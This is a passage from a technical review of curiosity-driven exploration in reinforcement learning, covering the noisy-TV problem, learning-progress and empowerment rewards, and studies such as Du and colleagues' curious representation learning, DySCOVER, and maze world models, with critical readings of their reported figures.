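| Inverse model | Inferring the action | No | Yes | Maybe |

Stable features matter because the reward already changes as the forward model improves. If the encoder is still being trained, the features that the forward model predicts change too, and part of its error comes from that training rather than from the game.

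Burda and colleagues compared all four kinds of features on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Pixels did badly in every game. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse features, and training with them was somewhat unstable. They ran only random and inverse features on all 48 games. Agents with inverse features outscored random play in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. (Over most of training, the shares were about 71% and 67%.) In a direct comparison, inverse features did better than random features in 55% of the games.

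That last figure is about 26 games out of 48, and a fair coin flipped 48 times would land heads at least 26 times in about a third of trials. So the study gives no good evidence that training the encoder helped exploration on Atari. Burda and colleagues suggest that the games are visually simple enough for random features to preserve what matters. Anand and colleagues' probe results fit this explanation, since their untrained encoder scored slightly higher than their autoencoder.

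Learned features seemed to have an advantage on new levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level and then on another, with curiosity as the only reward. When the new level had similar colours, the earlier training helped both agents with random features and agents with learned inverse features. When the colours changed from day to night, it helped only the agent with inverse features. A plausible reason is that a change of colour alters random features throughout, whereas an encoder that has learned to track Mario's movements can partly ignore it.

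The evidence is thin, however. It comes from two pairs of levels, and training continued on the new level, so the experiment did not test how well a frozen encoder transfers. Burda and colleagues call for more analysis across a wider range of levels.

Further training with a curiosity reward can also damage a policy. In the earlier Mario experiments of Pathak and colleagues, an agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After more training on the third level, it covered only 98. The agent repeatedly got stuck at the same difficult point, where it had already learned to predict everything within reach, so the reward fell almost to zero and the policy slowly deteriorated.

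### The noisy-TV problem

Curiosity is meant to reward prediction errors that come from too little experience, but random events, like the cars at the window, cause errors that never go away. If a feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a forward model's best prediction is 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25, however long it trains. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random pictures.

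Burda and colleagues tested the effect of such a television in a virtual maze of nine rooms. Without the television, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television, and an action that switched it to a random channel, drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse features, although some agents did learn to reach the goal after much longer training.

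Inverse features could not solve the problem here because the agent controlled the television. Pressing the button changes the picture, so the picture helps identify the action, and training encourages the encoder to keep some information about the picture. But the new channel is random, so the forward model's error stays high. In the VizDoom test, by contrast, the white noise changed regardless of what the agent did.

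Randomness in the controls can cause the same problem as a television. In the Atari experiments of *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent with a forward-model reward learned to go back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, because near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without curiosity and 8,152 for one with random network distillation.

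Distillation avoids this problem because the target's output depends only on the current image. Once the predictor has seen both rooms often enough, neither gives much reward, even though the agent cannot tell which one comes next. But a screen that never shows the same picture twice could keep giving reward, since each picture may still be unfamiliar.

### Disagreement and learning progress

Another remedy is to reward the agent for disagreement among forward models rather than for raw prediction error. In ensemble disagreement, which Pathak and others proposed in 2019, several forward models learn from the same experience, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. For the random feature above, well-trained models should all predict 0.5. Each prediction would be off by 0.5 every time, but the variance, and therefore the reward, would be zero.

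Learning progress, which Oudeyer and colleagues had used with their robots in 2007, is instead the drop in a model's error over time. Suppose the camera robot's error at the window has stayed at 0.9, while its error at the ball has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. A reward for raw error is 0.9 at the window and 0.3 at the ball, so the robot goes to the window. A reward for progress is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 at the window and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 at the ball, so the robot goes to the ball.

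Progress is difficult to measure in large networks, because the agent needs an older version of its model for comparison. Storing many old copies takes too much memory, while a copy from just one update ago is almost identical to the current model. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, keep a single old copy and move it slowly towards the current one. After each update they set

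θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new

with γ = 0.9995, so the old weights are an average over roughly the last 2,000 updates. The reward is the loss of the old model minus the loss of the new one.

They tested this in a virtual room where the agent stood in the centre and could only turn. Each quarter of the room contained moving spheres, and the agent could see only one quarter at a time. In the hardest version, spheres in three quarters moved at random, while those in the fourth followed a learnable pattern, such as one sphere chasing another. There were eight such patterns. An agent counted as fixated on noise if it spent far less of its time on the learnable pattern than an agent that turned at random. Final performance here is the inverse of the world model's final error, relative to the random agent:

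| Reward | Patterns with noise fixation | Final performance |
|---|---|---|
| Progress against a slowly moving average | 0 of 8 | 13.79 |
| Progress over one update | 0 of 8 | 2.46 |
| Random network distillation | 4 of 8 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement among three models | 7 of 8 | 0.76 |
| Raw prediction error | 8 of 8 | 0.59 |

Disagreement failed because the three models never converged on the same prediction for the random spheres. Random network distillation often failed because the random spheres appeared in the widest range of positions. Progress over one update did not lead to fixation, but in a room with a more even mix of behaviours it usually left the agent with no clear preference.

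The slow average has a large advantage, though Kim and colleagues plotted only the best five of ten runs per method, and memory limits kept the ensemble to three models. The experiment also didn't test learning visual features, because an "oracle" encoder supplied the positions of the spheres in view. It therefore shows that a progress reward leads the agent to more useful data, but not that an encoder would learn better features from that data.

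### Empowerment as a way to learn features

Training with the inverse loss could remove traffic from the learned features only if the agent's actions did not depend on the traffic. Bastankhah and colleagues argue that maximising empowerment leads an agent to such policies. Under this report's definitions, empowerment is a competence reward, not a form of curiosity, but it combines exploration with an inverse model in a closely related way.

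As in other skill-discovery methods, the agent follows a skill with a label z, and a classifier guesses the label. Here the classifier, q(z | φ(s₀), ψ(s⁺)), uses encodings of the starting state s₀ and a later state s⁺. Its loss, −log q, trains both encoders. The policy's reward is log q − log p(z | s₀), which is high when the later state makes the skill easy to recognise. The classifier is in effect an inverse model that infers a whole course of behaviour instead of a single action. The policy and the encoders both improve the same prediction, whereas a curious policy looks for places where its model fails.

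The proof that the traffic can be ignored has two steps. First, the later traffic carries no information about the skill, because no skill affects it. Second, reacting to the traffic does not widen the range of outcomes the robot can reach in the room. A policy that turns left or right depending on the next car has the same effect on the room as one that turns partly at random, and a policy that ignores the traffic can produce the same distribution of outcomes. So at least one of the best sets of skills ignores the traffic.

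"At least one" does not rule out equally good skills that react to the traffic. To conclude that the encoders ignore the traffic, Bastankhah and colleagues have to assume that the agent chooses the policies that depend least on the state and that the encoders retain only necessary information. They also assume that the agent observes the full state.

The encoder φ groups states that offer the same possible futures, while the encoder ψ groups states that the agent can reach in the same ways. If the robot arrives at a door that is randomly locked half the time, ψ encodes the locked and open doors identically because the robot reached both by the same route. φ separates them because the open door leads to more places. In a small worked example, forcing the two encoders to group states alike cut empowerment from one bit (0.69 in natural-logarithm units) to zero. When the environment is random,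 even the two together can miss features that matter for control. The guarantee that ψ captures them all requires deterministic dynamics and, for any two states, a starting point from which the agent can reach either in the same fixed number of steps.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested METRA, an existing skill-learning method, in a simple maze, on a simulated four-legged robot and in a kitchen seen through images. They added noise that changed gradually and that the agent could not influence. The encodings varied at least about 1,000 times more with the real state than with the noise. With the encoder frozen, agents that learned a task from its encodings earned higher returns than agents that received the noisy observations directly. A linear probe also recovered the agent's position in the maze almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence, because the position made up two of the encoder's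 seven inputs and an untrained encoder might well pass the same test.

The theory also assumes a classifier that computes the probabilities exactly, but real estimates of empowerment can be poor. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compared several estimators. One based on skills gave its maximum value almost everywhere, so it could hardly guide an agent toward any particular place. Another was practically unbounded.

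### Learning features from distant futures

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, train their encoders to recognise what comes later. One encoder, φ, receives a state and an action, and another, ψ, receives a possible future state. For each state and action, the training batch contains one state that really followed, usually within the next hundred or so steps, and K − 1 others from elsewhere in the agent's experience. If dⱼ is the distance between φ(s, a) and the encoding of candidate j, and candidate 1 is the true one, the loss is essentially

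−log [exp(−d₁) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)]

A contrastive loss trains both encoders. When four candidate futures are at equal distances, the true one has probability 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If training brings the true future to distance 1 and leaves the others at distance 3, its probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

The policy's reward is d₁, the distance that the encoders are trained to shrink. The policy therefore learns to reach situations that the encoders cannot yet match to their futures, and the encoders then train on those situations. Curious Representation Learning, an earlier method for images, also rewards the policy for the encoder's contrastive error, but the features it learns do not involve time.

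If the encoders were perfect, the average reward would be

H(S_f | s, a) + E[log p(s_f)]

where s_f is the future state. The first term is high when many futures are possible. The second is high when those futures are states the agent has visited often. The agent thus prefers places from which it could end up in many familiar states, and unlike most curiosity rewards this one does not fade to zero as the agent learns.

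The loss favours any feature that helps match a state with the states that follow it. A television picture that changes at random at every step does not help, so the encoders can drop it. In a 256 by 256 grid world with a region of such noise, the agent still visited every cell.

But a feature can be predictable over time without being under the agent's control. The position of a slow cloud would help match a state with its future, so this loss encourages the agent to represent it, whereas the empowerment loss does not. The colour of the wallpaper would also help if it changed between episodes, because it would show which candidates came from the right episode. Taking more of the false candidates from the same episode removes that shortcut. Mohamed and colleagues found that this improved exploration for a simulated humanoid and a robot arm, but they did not examine which features had changed.

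With no extrinsic reward, their agents visited more distinct states in two mazes and a robot arm task than agents using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module or random network distillation. The humanoid learned to escape from a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall. Compared with a closer competitor, which rewards an agent for reaching states many time steps away from those it has already visited in an episode, their method performed similarly with a four-legged robot, better with the humanoid and worse with the arm.

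Exploration became much worse when Mohamed and colleagues replaced the two encoders in the reward with a single network that scored the state, action and future together. These agents all received lists of variables, such as joint angles and the position of a cube, so none had to learn to interpret camera images. The researchers leave images to future work.

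## Does curiosity gather better images for learning to see?

In the data route, curiosity helps an encoder only by determining which images it trains on. To test this, an experimenter trains the same kind of encoder with the same loss on images collected by different explorers, some curious and some not.

Robots gathered their own images for visual learning before researchers used curiosity to guide them. In *The Curious Robot*, Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues (2016) had a Baxter robot grasp, push and poke objects on a table. They collected about 40,000 grasps, 5,500 pushes and 1,400 pressure readings, and 84,000 pairs of images, half of which showed the same object in different poses. They trained one network on all of these. It learned to predict the angles at which a grasp would succeed and how quickly the pressure would rise during a poke. It also learned to infer each push from the images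 before and after it, as an inverse model does, and to give similar encodings to images of the same object.

Despite the title, the robot was not curious in the sense used here. Fixed rules and random draws determined where it pushed and poked, and the network's errors had no influence on what it did next. (The simulated playroom agent of Haber and colleagues, in *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (2018), does have a second network that predicts its world model's errors.)

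Pinto and colleagues then trained the network further to recognise 25 kinds of household object in photographs. It got 35.4% right, compared with 25.0% for a network that started from random weights and 62.5% for one first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An autoencoder trained on the same robot's images reached only 29.6%, which suggests that the network's gain came more from its training losses than from the images. Grasping seems to have contributed most. Accuracy fell to 30.9% without the grasps, but was 35.6% without the pushes, slightly higher than with them.

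### An agent that looks for images its encoder cannot match

*Curious Representation Learning for Embodied Intelligence* (Du, Gan and Isola, 2021) uses an image encoder's failures to guide an agent's exploration. The agent moves through 3D scans of real houses in a simulator. It can step forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or tilt its camera, and it receives only colour images. It explores to gather images for training this encoder, φ, which is separate from the policy's own image encoder.

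This second encoder learns by matching. For each image, the program makes two altered versions by cropping, flipping and recolouring it. Let sᵢₖ be the similarity, from −1 to 1, between the encodings of the first version of image i and the second version of image k. The loss for image i is essentially

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)]

with τ = 0.07. Like the loss of Mohamed and colleagues, it is contrastive, but it matches two versions of one image instead of a state with its future. The encoder minimises this loss on the images the policy collects, while the policy tries to collect images on which the loss is high:

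max over π, min over φ, of the expected sum of L(φ, xₜ)

The policy is meant to leave a room once the encoder has learned to match its views, and to look for a room that the encoder still gets wrong.

At first, the agent earned the highest reward by standing still, which raised the loss but produced the least useful images. Suppose the batch contains 100 images. If they are all different, with a similarity of 0.9 between versions of the same image and 0.3 between versions of different images, the loss is about 0.02. If the agent has not moved, all 100 images are the same and no encoder can tell which versions belong together, so the average loss is at least log 100, or about 4.6.

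Du and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the policy only for the mismatch within a pair, 1 − sᵢᵢ, scaled by the spread of past rewards. An agent that stands still now earns less and less, because the encoder soon learns to match two versions of the same view. This is no longer strictly a minimax game, since the encoder minimises the whole loss and the policy maximises only part of it. A view with a window on one side and a bare wall on the other could also keep earning reward after the encoder has learned all it can from it, because two random crops of that view can have almost nothing in common.

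### Did the curious agent's images make the difference?

The curious agent explored for 10 million steps and covered more ground than agents that moved at random or used random network distillation, and about as much as one with a count-based novelty reward. Its images were also slightly more varied. They scored 0.728 on a standard measure of how different images look from one another, compared with 0.717 for the count-based agent and 0.708 for the random one.

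To test the encoders, Du and colleagues froze them and trained new policies on top for two tasks. In ImageNav, the agent receives a picture taken somewhere in the house and has to go to that spot. In ObjectNav, it has to find a given kind of object. The usual score is SPL (success weighted by path length). A failed attempt counts as 0, and a successful one counts as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts, taking a path twice as long as the shortest one, has an SPL of 0.05. SoftSPL gives partial credit for ending up closer to the goal. Du and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the encodings to recognise scenes in real photographs from the Places collection.

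| Encoder | ImageNav, SoftSPL | ImageNav, success | ObjectNav, SoftSPL | ObjectNav, success | Photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching loss, curious agent's images | 0.219 | 5.8% | 0.119 | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Matching loss, count-based agent's images | 0.183 | 5.7% | 0.110 | 2.6% | not reported |
| Matching loss, random agent's images | 0.195 | 5.4% | 0.076 | 1.1% | not reported |
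| ATC (another contrastive loss), curious agent's images | 0.172 | 5.9% | 0.058 | 0.3% | 14.8% |
| Labelled ImageNet photographs | 0.143 | 5.0% | 0.062 | 1.0% | 54.6% |
| Learned from the task reward alone | 0.173 | 3.9% | 0.037 | 0.3% | not reported |

The top three rows test the data route, because only the explorer differs. On ImageNav, the curious agent's images gave a SoftSPL 0.024 higher than the random agent's, a gap of about two standard errors. The gap to the count-based agent was larger, at about three standard errors. On ObjectNav, the curious agent clearly beat the random agent, but its lead over the count-based agent was smaller than one standard error. Its lead in success rate (4.0% against 2.6%) depends on one run. The five curious runs scored 12%, 4%, 3%, 1% and 0%, and without the best run the average would be 2%.

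These standard errors probably understate the uncertainty, because the repeated runs seem to have retrained the navigation policy on a single pre-trained encoder for each method. If so, the standard errors do not include how much the result would vary if the agent explored the houses again from the start.

The loss mattered at least as much as the images. An encoder trained with ATC on images gathered by the curious policy did worse on both tasks than one trained with the matching loss on images from random wandering. Curiosity seems to have helped when the encoder already had a suitable loss.

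Du and colleagues did not report the photograph test for encoders trained on the random and count-based agents' images, so it cannot show whether curiosity gathered better data. The 21.2% is well above the 9.2% of an untrained encoder, but images from any route through the houses might have produced some or all of that gain. It is also not certain which scenes the photographs showed. The paper describes 59 kinds of indoor scene, but the list in its appendix has more than 100 names, most of them outdoors, such as "iceberg" and "wheat field". The appendix may instead list the scenes that the researchers left out.

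A smaller experiment by Du and colleagues does compare explorers on photographs. Each agent explored a single house without ever starting over, which is closer to how an infant lives. The correct scene was among the classifier's top five guesses for 11.0% of the photographs with the curious agent's encoder, 9.5% with the random agent's and 9.0% with the count-based agent's. But guessing at random among 59 classes would give 8.5%, and an untrained encoder scored 27.6% in the main experiment. If both experiments used the same test, training in one house left every encoder much worse at recognising photographs than an untrained one.

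The encoders also rank differently on recognising photographs and on navigating. The ImageNet encoder was by far the best at photographs but one of the weakest on ImageNav, even excluding a run that failed almost completely. The curious and ImageNet encoders scored similarly on a third task, in which the agent imitated demonstrations to follow written instructions. In unfamiliar rooms, the curious encoder led by 16.9% to 16.4% with one training method and trailed by 21.8% to 22.2% with another.

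### An impossible score in the tables

Du and colleagues also tested an encoder from an agent trained with task rewards to reach given coordinates. On ObjectNav, they report an SPL of 0.0390 (3.9%) and a success rate of 0.7% for this encoder. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because SPL cannot exceed the success rate when each success adds at most 1 to the total and each failure adds nothing. The published conference version has the same two numbers.

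A misplaced decimal point would explain it. The appendix lists three runs for this encoder, with SPLs of 0.0021, 0.0064 and 0.0310, and the last is again higher than its success rate of 1.0%. If the last SPL should be 0.0031, the average is 0.0039, exactly a tenth of the printed figure. As printed, this encoder, which was trained on task rewards, has by far the best SPL on ObjectNav, but with the correction it falls well behind the curious agent's 0.0144.

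One of the curious encoder's runs has an SPL of 0.0099 but no successes, and a misplaced decimal point cannot explain this. The main table's caption gives the number of repetitions first as five and then as three. The appendix lists five runs for every method except the coordinate-reaching agent, which has three. For each of the three explorers, the average SoftSPL of the listed runs is within 0.005 of the printed average, so the main comparison still holds.

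### The policy's own encoder

The curious policy has its own encoder, which learned from the curiosity reward as the policy explored. This policy route produced poor features for recognition here. On the photographs, the policy's encoder scored 4.7%, compared with 21.2% for the encoder trained on the images it collected and 9.2% for an untrained one. Encoders from the coordinate-reaching agent and an agent rewarded by random network distillation did no better, scoring 4.3% and 2.6% respectively.

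So a policy can be good at finding informative images even if its encoder extracts little from them, since it needs only features that help predict its reward. Anand and colleagues found something similar in Atari, where probes often did worse on agents trained on the game score than on untrained networks. Scene recognition tests only one kind of feature, though. The policy's encoder may well have contained features useful for getting around a house, but Du and colleagues did not report a navigation test for it.

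Training on reward can also damage an encoder that is already good. When Du and colleagues let the ObjectNav reward adjust the curious encoder's weights, SoftSPL rose much more slowly than with frozen weights. They attribute this to noisy gradients, since the reward is rare and depends on many actions. But when an agent started from random weights, freezing its encoder lowered SoftSPL by more than 0.07. That encoder therefore learned something from the task reward, but less than the curious encoder had already learned from the houses.

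Some tasks can't reveal differences between encoders. In PointNav, the agent has a compass and must reach a given position. A policy with a frozen random encoder did exactly as well as one that could train its encoder, presumably because within 10 million steps the agents learned to follow the compass and made little use of the images.

### Adding curiosity to an agent with a task

The agent in the houses explored first and learned a task later, whereas Aljalbout, Ulmer and Triebel (2021), in *Seeking Visual Discomfort*, added a curious policy to agents that were already learning tasks from images. Their method, CuRe, trains one policy on the task reward and another on the error of the encoder's own loss, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The curious policy chooses about 20% of the actions. In a shorter early version, *Making Curiosity Explicit in Vision-based RL* (2021), they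 had noted that giving both rewards to a single policy could make the agent worse than one with no curiosity. With separate policies, curiosity improved training on all six simulated control tasks, especially where the original agent had hardly learned anything. But both policies also adjusted the shared encoder, so this result combines the effects of all three routes.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the data. Aljalbout and colleagues pre-trained the autoencoder for 500,000 steps on images from either a random or a curious policy, then trained the agent on each task. In the harder of two reaching tasks, the average return was 431 after curious pre-training, 84 after random pre-training and 169 with none. In a task where the agent must swing a ball into a cup, the returns were 504, 955 and 953 respectively. They suggest that this task was too simple to need a curious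 explorer, which would explain why curiosity did not help but not why it cut the return almost in half.

### DySCOVER and the error one should expect

An agent that seeks images it cannot reconstruct ignores how those images come about. A robot arm might hold an odd pose that its autoencoder reconstructs badly, collecting nearly the same image repeatedly until the autoencoder has learned it. In *Learning to See through Action* (October 2026), Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues tested whether such an agent learns to see better if it also seeks movements whose consequences it cannot predict.

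Their system, DySCOVER, follows an earlier one, Push, See, Predict (2025), which also used prediction error to collect images for visual learning. According to Zarifis and colleagues, the earlier system split every image into a fixed number of objects, chose among predefined pushes, learned in separate stages, and was compared mainly with random or hand-designed exploration. DySCOVER doesn't divide images into objects, and its policy, autoencoder and world model all keep learning throughout. It is also compared with a baseline that is harder to beat, an agent that is already curious about images.

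The simulated robot is an arm with a humanlike hand, filmed by a fixed camera. An autoencoder encodes the images, and a world model predicts the next encoding. The world model also has a memory of earlier steps, because a single image does not show how fast the arm is moving. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithms finite, the reward is

r = α·e_V + β·max(0, log e_W − log b)

where e_V is the autoencoder's error on the new image, e_W is the world model's error, and α and β are fixed weights. The baseline b comes from a small additional network that predicts how large the world model's error will be for a given encoding, action and memory. It learns from earlier rounds of experience, so it lags behind.

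Without the baseline, violent movements would score higher because they change the image a lot and are therefore hard to predict. Suppose a wild swing gives an error of 0.4 and the baseline network predicts 0.4. The second term is then log 1 = 0. If a gentle nudge gives an error of 0.2 where the network predicted 0.05, the term is log 4, or about 1.4. Raw error would have ranked the swing above the nudge. In the example recordings that Zarifis and colleagues show, the arm moved more smoothly with the baseline than without it.

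This reward resembles learning progress but is almost its opposite. The agent receives it for a transition when the model's prediction error is higher than past errors would suggest, and receives nothing when the model has improved on that transition.

The baseline removes the reward for steady noise, but perhaps not for noise that varies. If an unpredictable event gives an error of 0.1 half the time and 0.7 otherwise, the network should learn to expect about 0.4. The term is then log(0.7/0.4), or 0.56, half the time and zero the rest, so it averages 0.28 however long the robot watches. Zarifis and colleagues had nothing like a noisy television in their scenes, so they did not test this.

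The design is good for testing the effect of data. The autoencoder learns only by reconstructing images, with the same architecture and schedule in every condition, and neither the world model's loss nor the policy's updates alter the encoder. The world model can therefore affect the encoder only through the images the robot collects.

After 10 million steps, Zarifis and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on 3,000 images of the robot in random poses:

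| What the robot sought | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) | Compared with visual curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 4.08 | 25.9% higher |
| Images it reconstructed badly (visual curiosity) | 3.24 | |
| World-model error only | 3.12 | 3.7% lower |
| Both, with raw world-model error | 3.02 | 6.8% lower |
| Both, with the learned baseline (DySCOVER) | 2.77 | 14.5% lower |

The baseline accounts for more than half of DySCOVER's gain. DySCOVER also learned faster, matching in about 4 million steps what visual curiosity reached in 10 million. The advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, since over three runs the error varied by only about 2% for visual curiosity and 4% for DySCOVER. The advantage was 15.3% when the robot could store only 16,000 images instead of 200,000, and 9.5% with a different arm.

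The researchers then put objects in the scene and trained for another million steps. DySCOVER's error was 5.6% lower than visual curiosity's over the whole image, but 24% lower on the robot and 17% lower on the objects. The robot also disturbed the objects more under DySCOVER, where the largest distance it moved any object in a round of training averaged 17.9 cm, compared with 12.2 cm under visual curiosity. DySCOVER had started this phase with a better autoencoder, so Zarifis and colleagues gave a visually curious agent the same one. That agent's error was still about 5% higher than DySCOVER's at the end, which suggests that the images DySCOVER gathered in this phase helped as well.

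### What does a better reconstruction prove?

The 14.5% fall in squared error was a small improvement in absolute terms, because both autoencoders were already accurate. The typical error per pixel, found by taking the square root, fell from 1.8% to about 1.7% of the brightness range. The errors on the robot and the objects are more informative, since the empty background makes up much of each image and is easy to draw. The gain was largest on these parts, which a robot would need to see. This is evidence against the worry that an autoencoder can improve its score while ignoring small objects.

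But the better reconstructions may not come from a better encoder. Each autoencoder's encoder and decoder were both trained on the images the robot collected, and a decoder trained on more poses of the hand can reconstruct them better even from the same encoding. A fairer comparison would freeze the encoders and train a new decoder for each on the same images. Probing the encodings for the joint angles and the positions of the objects would be more direct still. Zarifis and colleagues did neither, and they leave tests on tasks such as grasping to future work.

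Evidence suggests that better images can improve reconstruction without making the encoder more useful. Merckling, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2022), in *Exploratory State Representation Learning*, trained two autoencoders on images from a small robot in a U-shaped maze. One learned from random exploration starting at a fixed point, and the other from episodes that started anywhere in the maze. The wider exploration gave a lower reconstruction error on new images. The researchers then froze both encoders and trained policies to reach a goal in the maze. Both policies reached it 34% of the time, little better than the 27% for a policy with an untrained encoder.

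An autoencoder encodes one image at a time, and different places in the maze can look alike. The encoding may therefore not show which stretch of wall the agent is seeing, even if the decoder can redraw it sharply. More varied images do not solve this problem. In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, more varied images did help a little, raising the score from 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is the score of an agent that receives the true state.

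The researchers' own method, XSRL, carries its encoding forward from step to step, so it can include information about where the robot has been. The encoder learns by predicting the next image. Its pixel error in the maze was higher than the autoencoders', partly because predicting an image is harder than redrawing one. But policies using its frozen encodings reached the goal 98% of the time, as often as policies that received the robot's true position. The predicted images showed the walls fairly clearly and the pattern on the floor poorly. In another version of the maze, one wall changed colour at random at every step. The predictions showed that wall as grey, yet the robot navigated just as well. An autoencoder would have to store the wall's colour to reduce its error, even though the robot doesn't need it.

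XSRL is also curious. Its policy seeks actions that an inverse model fails to infer, and situations in which the encoder's predictions have changed over recent training. It reached the far end of the maze almost twice as fast as a version rewarded only for varied actions, while a version with random actions almost never got there. It also had the lowest prediction error of the three on new images. But Merckling and colleagues did not train task policies on the encoders from the other two versions, so the 98% may be due more to the memory and the prediction loss than to the images gathered through curiosity.

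## How does the way an agent explores change its world model?

A world model can learn what follows from an action only if the agent has tried that action, or something like it. An agent that never opens a certain door gives its model no data on what lies behind it. Exploration therefore affects a world model by changing the data it learns from.

### A maze where only the behaviour varies

Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, trained agents with the same network, loss and maze that differed only in how readily they went after a reward. The maze is a binary tree. The path from the entrance forks in two, and each branch forks again, for six levels in total, giving 127 nodes, 64 of them dead ends. The agent can go left, right or back, and one dead end always holds a reward. The agent receives the number of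 its current node instead of an image, so it has no visual features to learn, only 252 deterministic transitions, one for each move available at each node.

The world model has a 64-number memory of earlier moves and a 16-number latent state, which plays the role of the encoding. For each move it works as follows:

1. One network, the prior, predicts the latent state from the memory, the current node and the intended action.
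2. Once the agent has moved, another network, the posterior, infers the latent state from the memory, the action and the node the agent reached.
3. The model updates its memory, then uses the memory and the latent state to predict the next node and the probability of a reward there.

Both networks output a probability distribution over latent states. Training improves the predictions in step 3 and brings the two distributions closer together.

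While exploring, the agent favours moves with a high expected information gain:

EIG(x, a) = H[p(z | h, a, x)] − E H[q(z | h, a, x′)]

Here x is the current node, a the action, h the memory, z the latent state and x′ a possible next node, while p is the prior and q the posterior. The first entropy is the model's uncertainty about the move before the agent makes it, and the second is the uncertainty expected to remain after the agent sees where the move leads. This is a form of curiosity, but the agent uses it to pick each move directly rather than to train a policy.

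At each exploring step, the agent switches to reward-seeking with probability p. It then follows a map of values built from its own reward predictions until it reaches the reward, after which it must explore for at least seven steps. Once it is free to switch again, an agent with p = 0.05 explores for about 20 steps on average before doing so.

Shilova and colleagues trained 30 agents for each value of p. At higher values of p, the model learned the maze more slowly and predicted the next node less accurately at the end of training. They balanced the prediction error across transitions, so an agent could not score well by learning only its usual route.

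The agents with the best world models were not the fastest to reach the reward. Agents with p = 0 had accurate models but took a long time because they never went back to the reward on purpose. The quickest agents had a p of about 0.025 to 0.05. Above that, agents were slower because they followed value maps that were still incomplete and seldom visited the places that would have corrected them.

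### The geometry of the latent states

A model may predict well without arranging its latent states in any orderly way, so Shilova and colleagues also measured their geometry. They used the prior's latent states and, for two of the three measures, stretches of path that led steadily towards a dead end or steadily back:

- *Spatial alignment* shows whether the latent states along a stretch are in order of depth in the maze. It projects them onto the direction in which they vary most and takes the absolute rank correlation with depth. A value of 1 means perfect order.
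- *Transition consistency* is the share of a latent state's nearest neighbours that belong to moves in the same direction, towards the dead ends or towards the entrance.
- *Tortuosity* is the length of the path through the latent states divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. For states at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is 2/1.41, or about 1.41, and for a straight path it is 1.

The exploratory agents did better on all three. Plots of their latent states showed branches like those of the maze, while the plots for strongly reward-driven agents showed compact clouds in which the two directions of movement overlapped. The loss has no term for this geometry, and the agents were identical except for p, so the difference must come from their behaviour.

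It is less clear how much of the difference lies in the model itself. The latent states came from the agents' own navigation, and two of the measures depend on the length of the stretches. A stretch of two states always has an alignment of 1, while stretches in random order average 0.67 with three states and below 0.4 with six. Short stretches also have less room to wind. If exploratory agents turned round more often, their shorter stretches would improve both scores without any change in the model. Running every model along the same paths would settle whether this explains the difference.

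Transition consistency has a different weakness. "Back" always leads towards the entrance, and the network receives the action as an input, so a probe could probably recover the direction from almost any of these models. Transition consistency measures how prominent the direction is in the latent states, not whether the agent had to discover it. The prediction error is stronger evidence that exploration improved the model.

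### Models trained on the paths of mice

Other researchers had earlier let thirsty mice explore a real maze of the same shape, with water at one dead end. Shilova and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on each mouse's sequence of moves, keeping the architecture and settings the same. They measured how widely each mouse ranged by the entropy of its visits,

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 127

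where pᵢ is the share of visits to node i. A mouse that visited all nodes equally often would score 1.

Models trained on wide-ranging mice had better-organised latent states on all three measures. The model trained on one such mouse, B5, formed clear branches. The model trained on C8, which kept mostly to routes leading to the water, did not, though it predicted well along those routes. The entropies of the mice roughly matched those of agents with p between 0 and 0.025, so even the less exploratory mice resembled agents that were only mildly reward-driven.

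The latent states belong to the models, and the study did not record from the animals' brains or control how much the mice explored. Shilova and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association and offer it as a prediction that neural recordings could test.

A high entropy does not show that a mouse was curious, either. An animal that chose randomly among the available moves would, in the long run, visit each node in proportion to the number of passages that meet there, which gives an entropy of about 0.97.

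### Can random exploration produce a good map?

The maze experiment compares information-seeking with reward-seeking but has no agent that moves at random. Its result might therefore be due to wide coverage of the maze, however the agent achieved it.

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, show that an agent can learn a useful map without any curiosity. They recorded 4 million moves in simulated mazes, each chosen at random from eight directions and standing still. From these they trained encoders to distinguish pairs of observations that really occurred τ steps apart from pairs put together at random. The encoders learn to estimate

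G(x, y, τ) = log [p(y | x, τ) / p₀(y)]

where p₀(y) is how often observation y occurs overall. If y follows x after τ steps four times as often as it occurs in general, G is log 4, or about 1.39.

G captures different information depending on τ. For an idealised random walk over very short times, −4ατG approaches the square of the shortest walkable distance between x and y, where α measures how fast the walk spreads. A point just behind a wall is therefore treated as far away. Over longer times, G reflects which regions connect. If a narrow doorway joins two rooms, it soon becomes hard to tell from a random walker's position which corner it started in, but the position indicates which room it started in for much longer.

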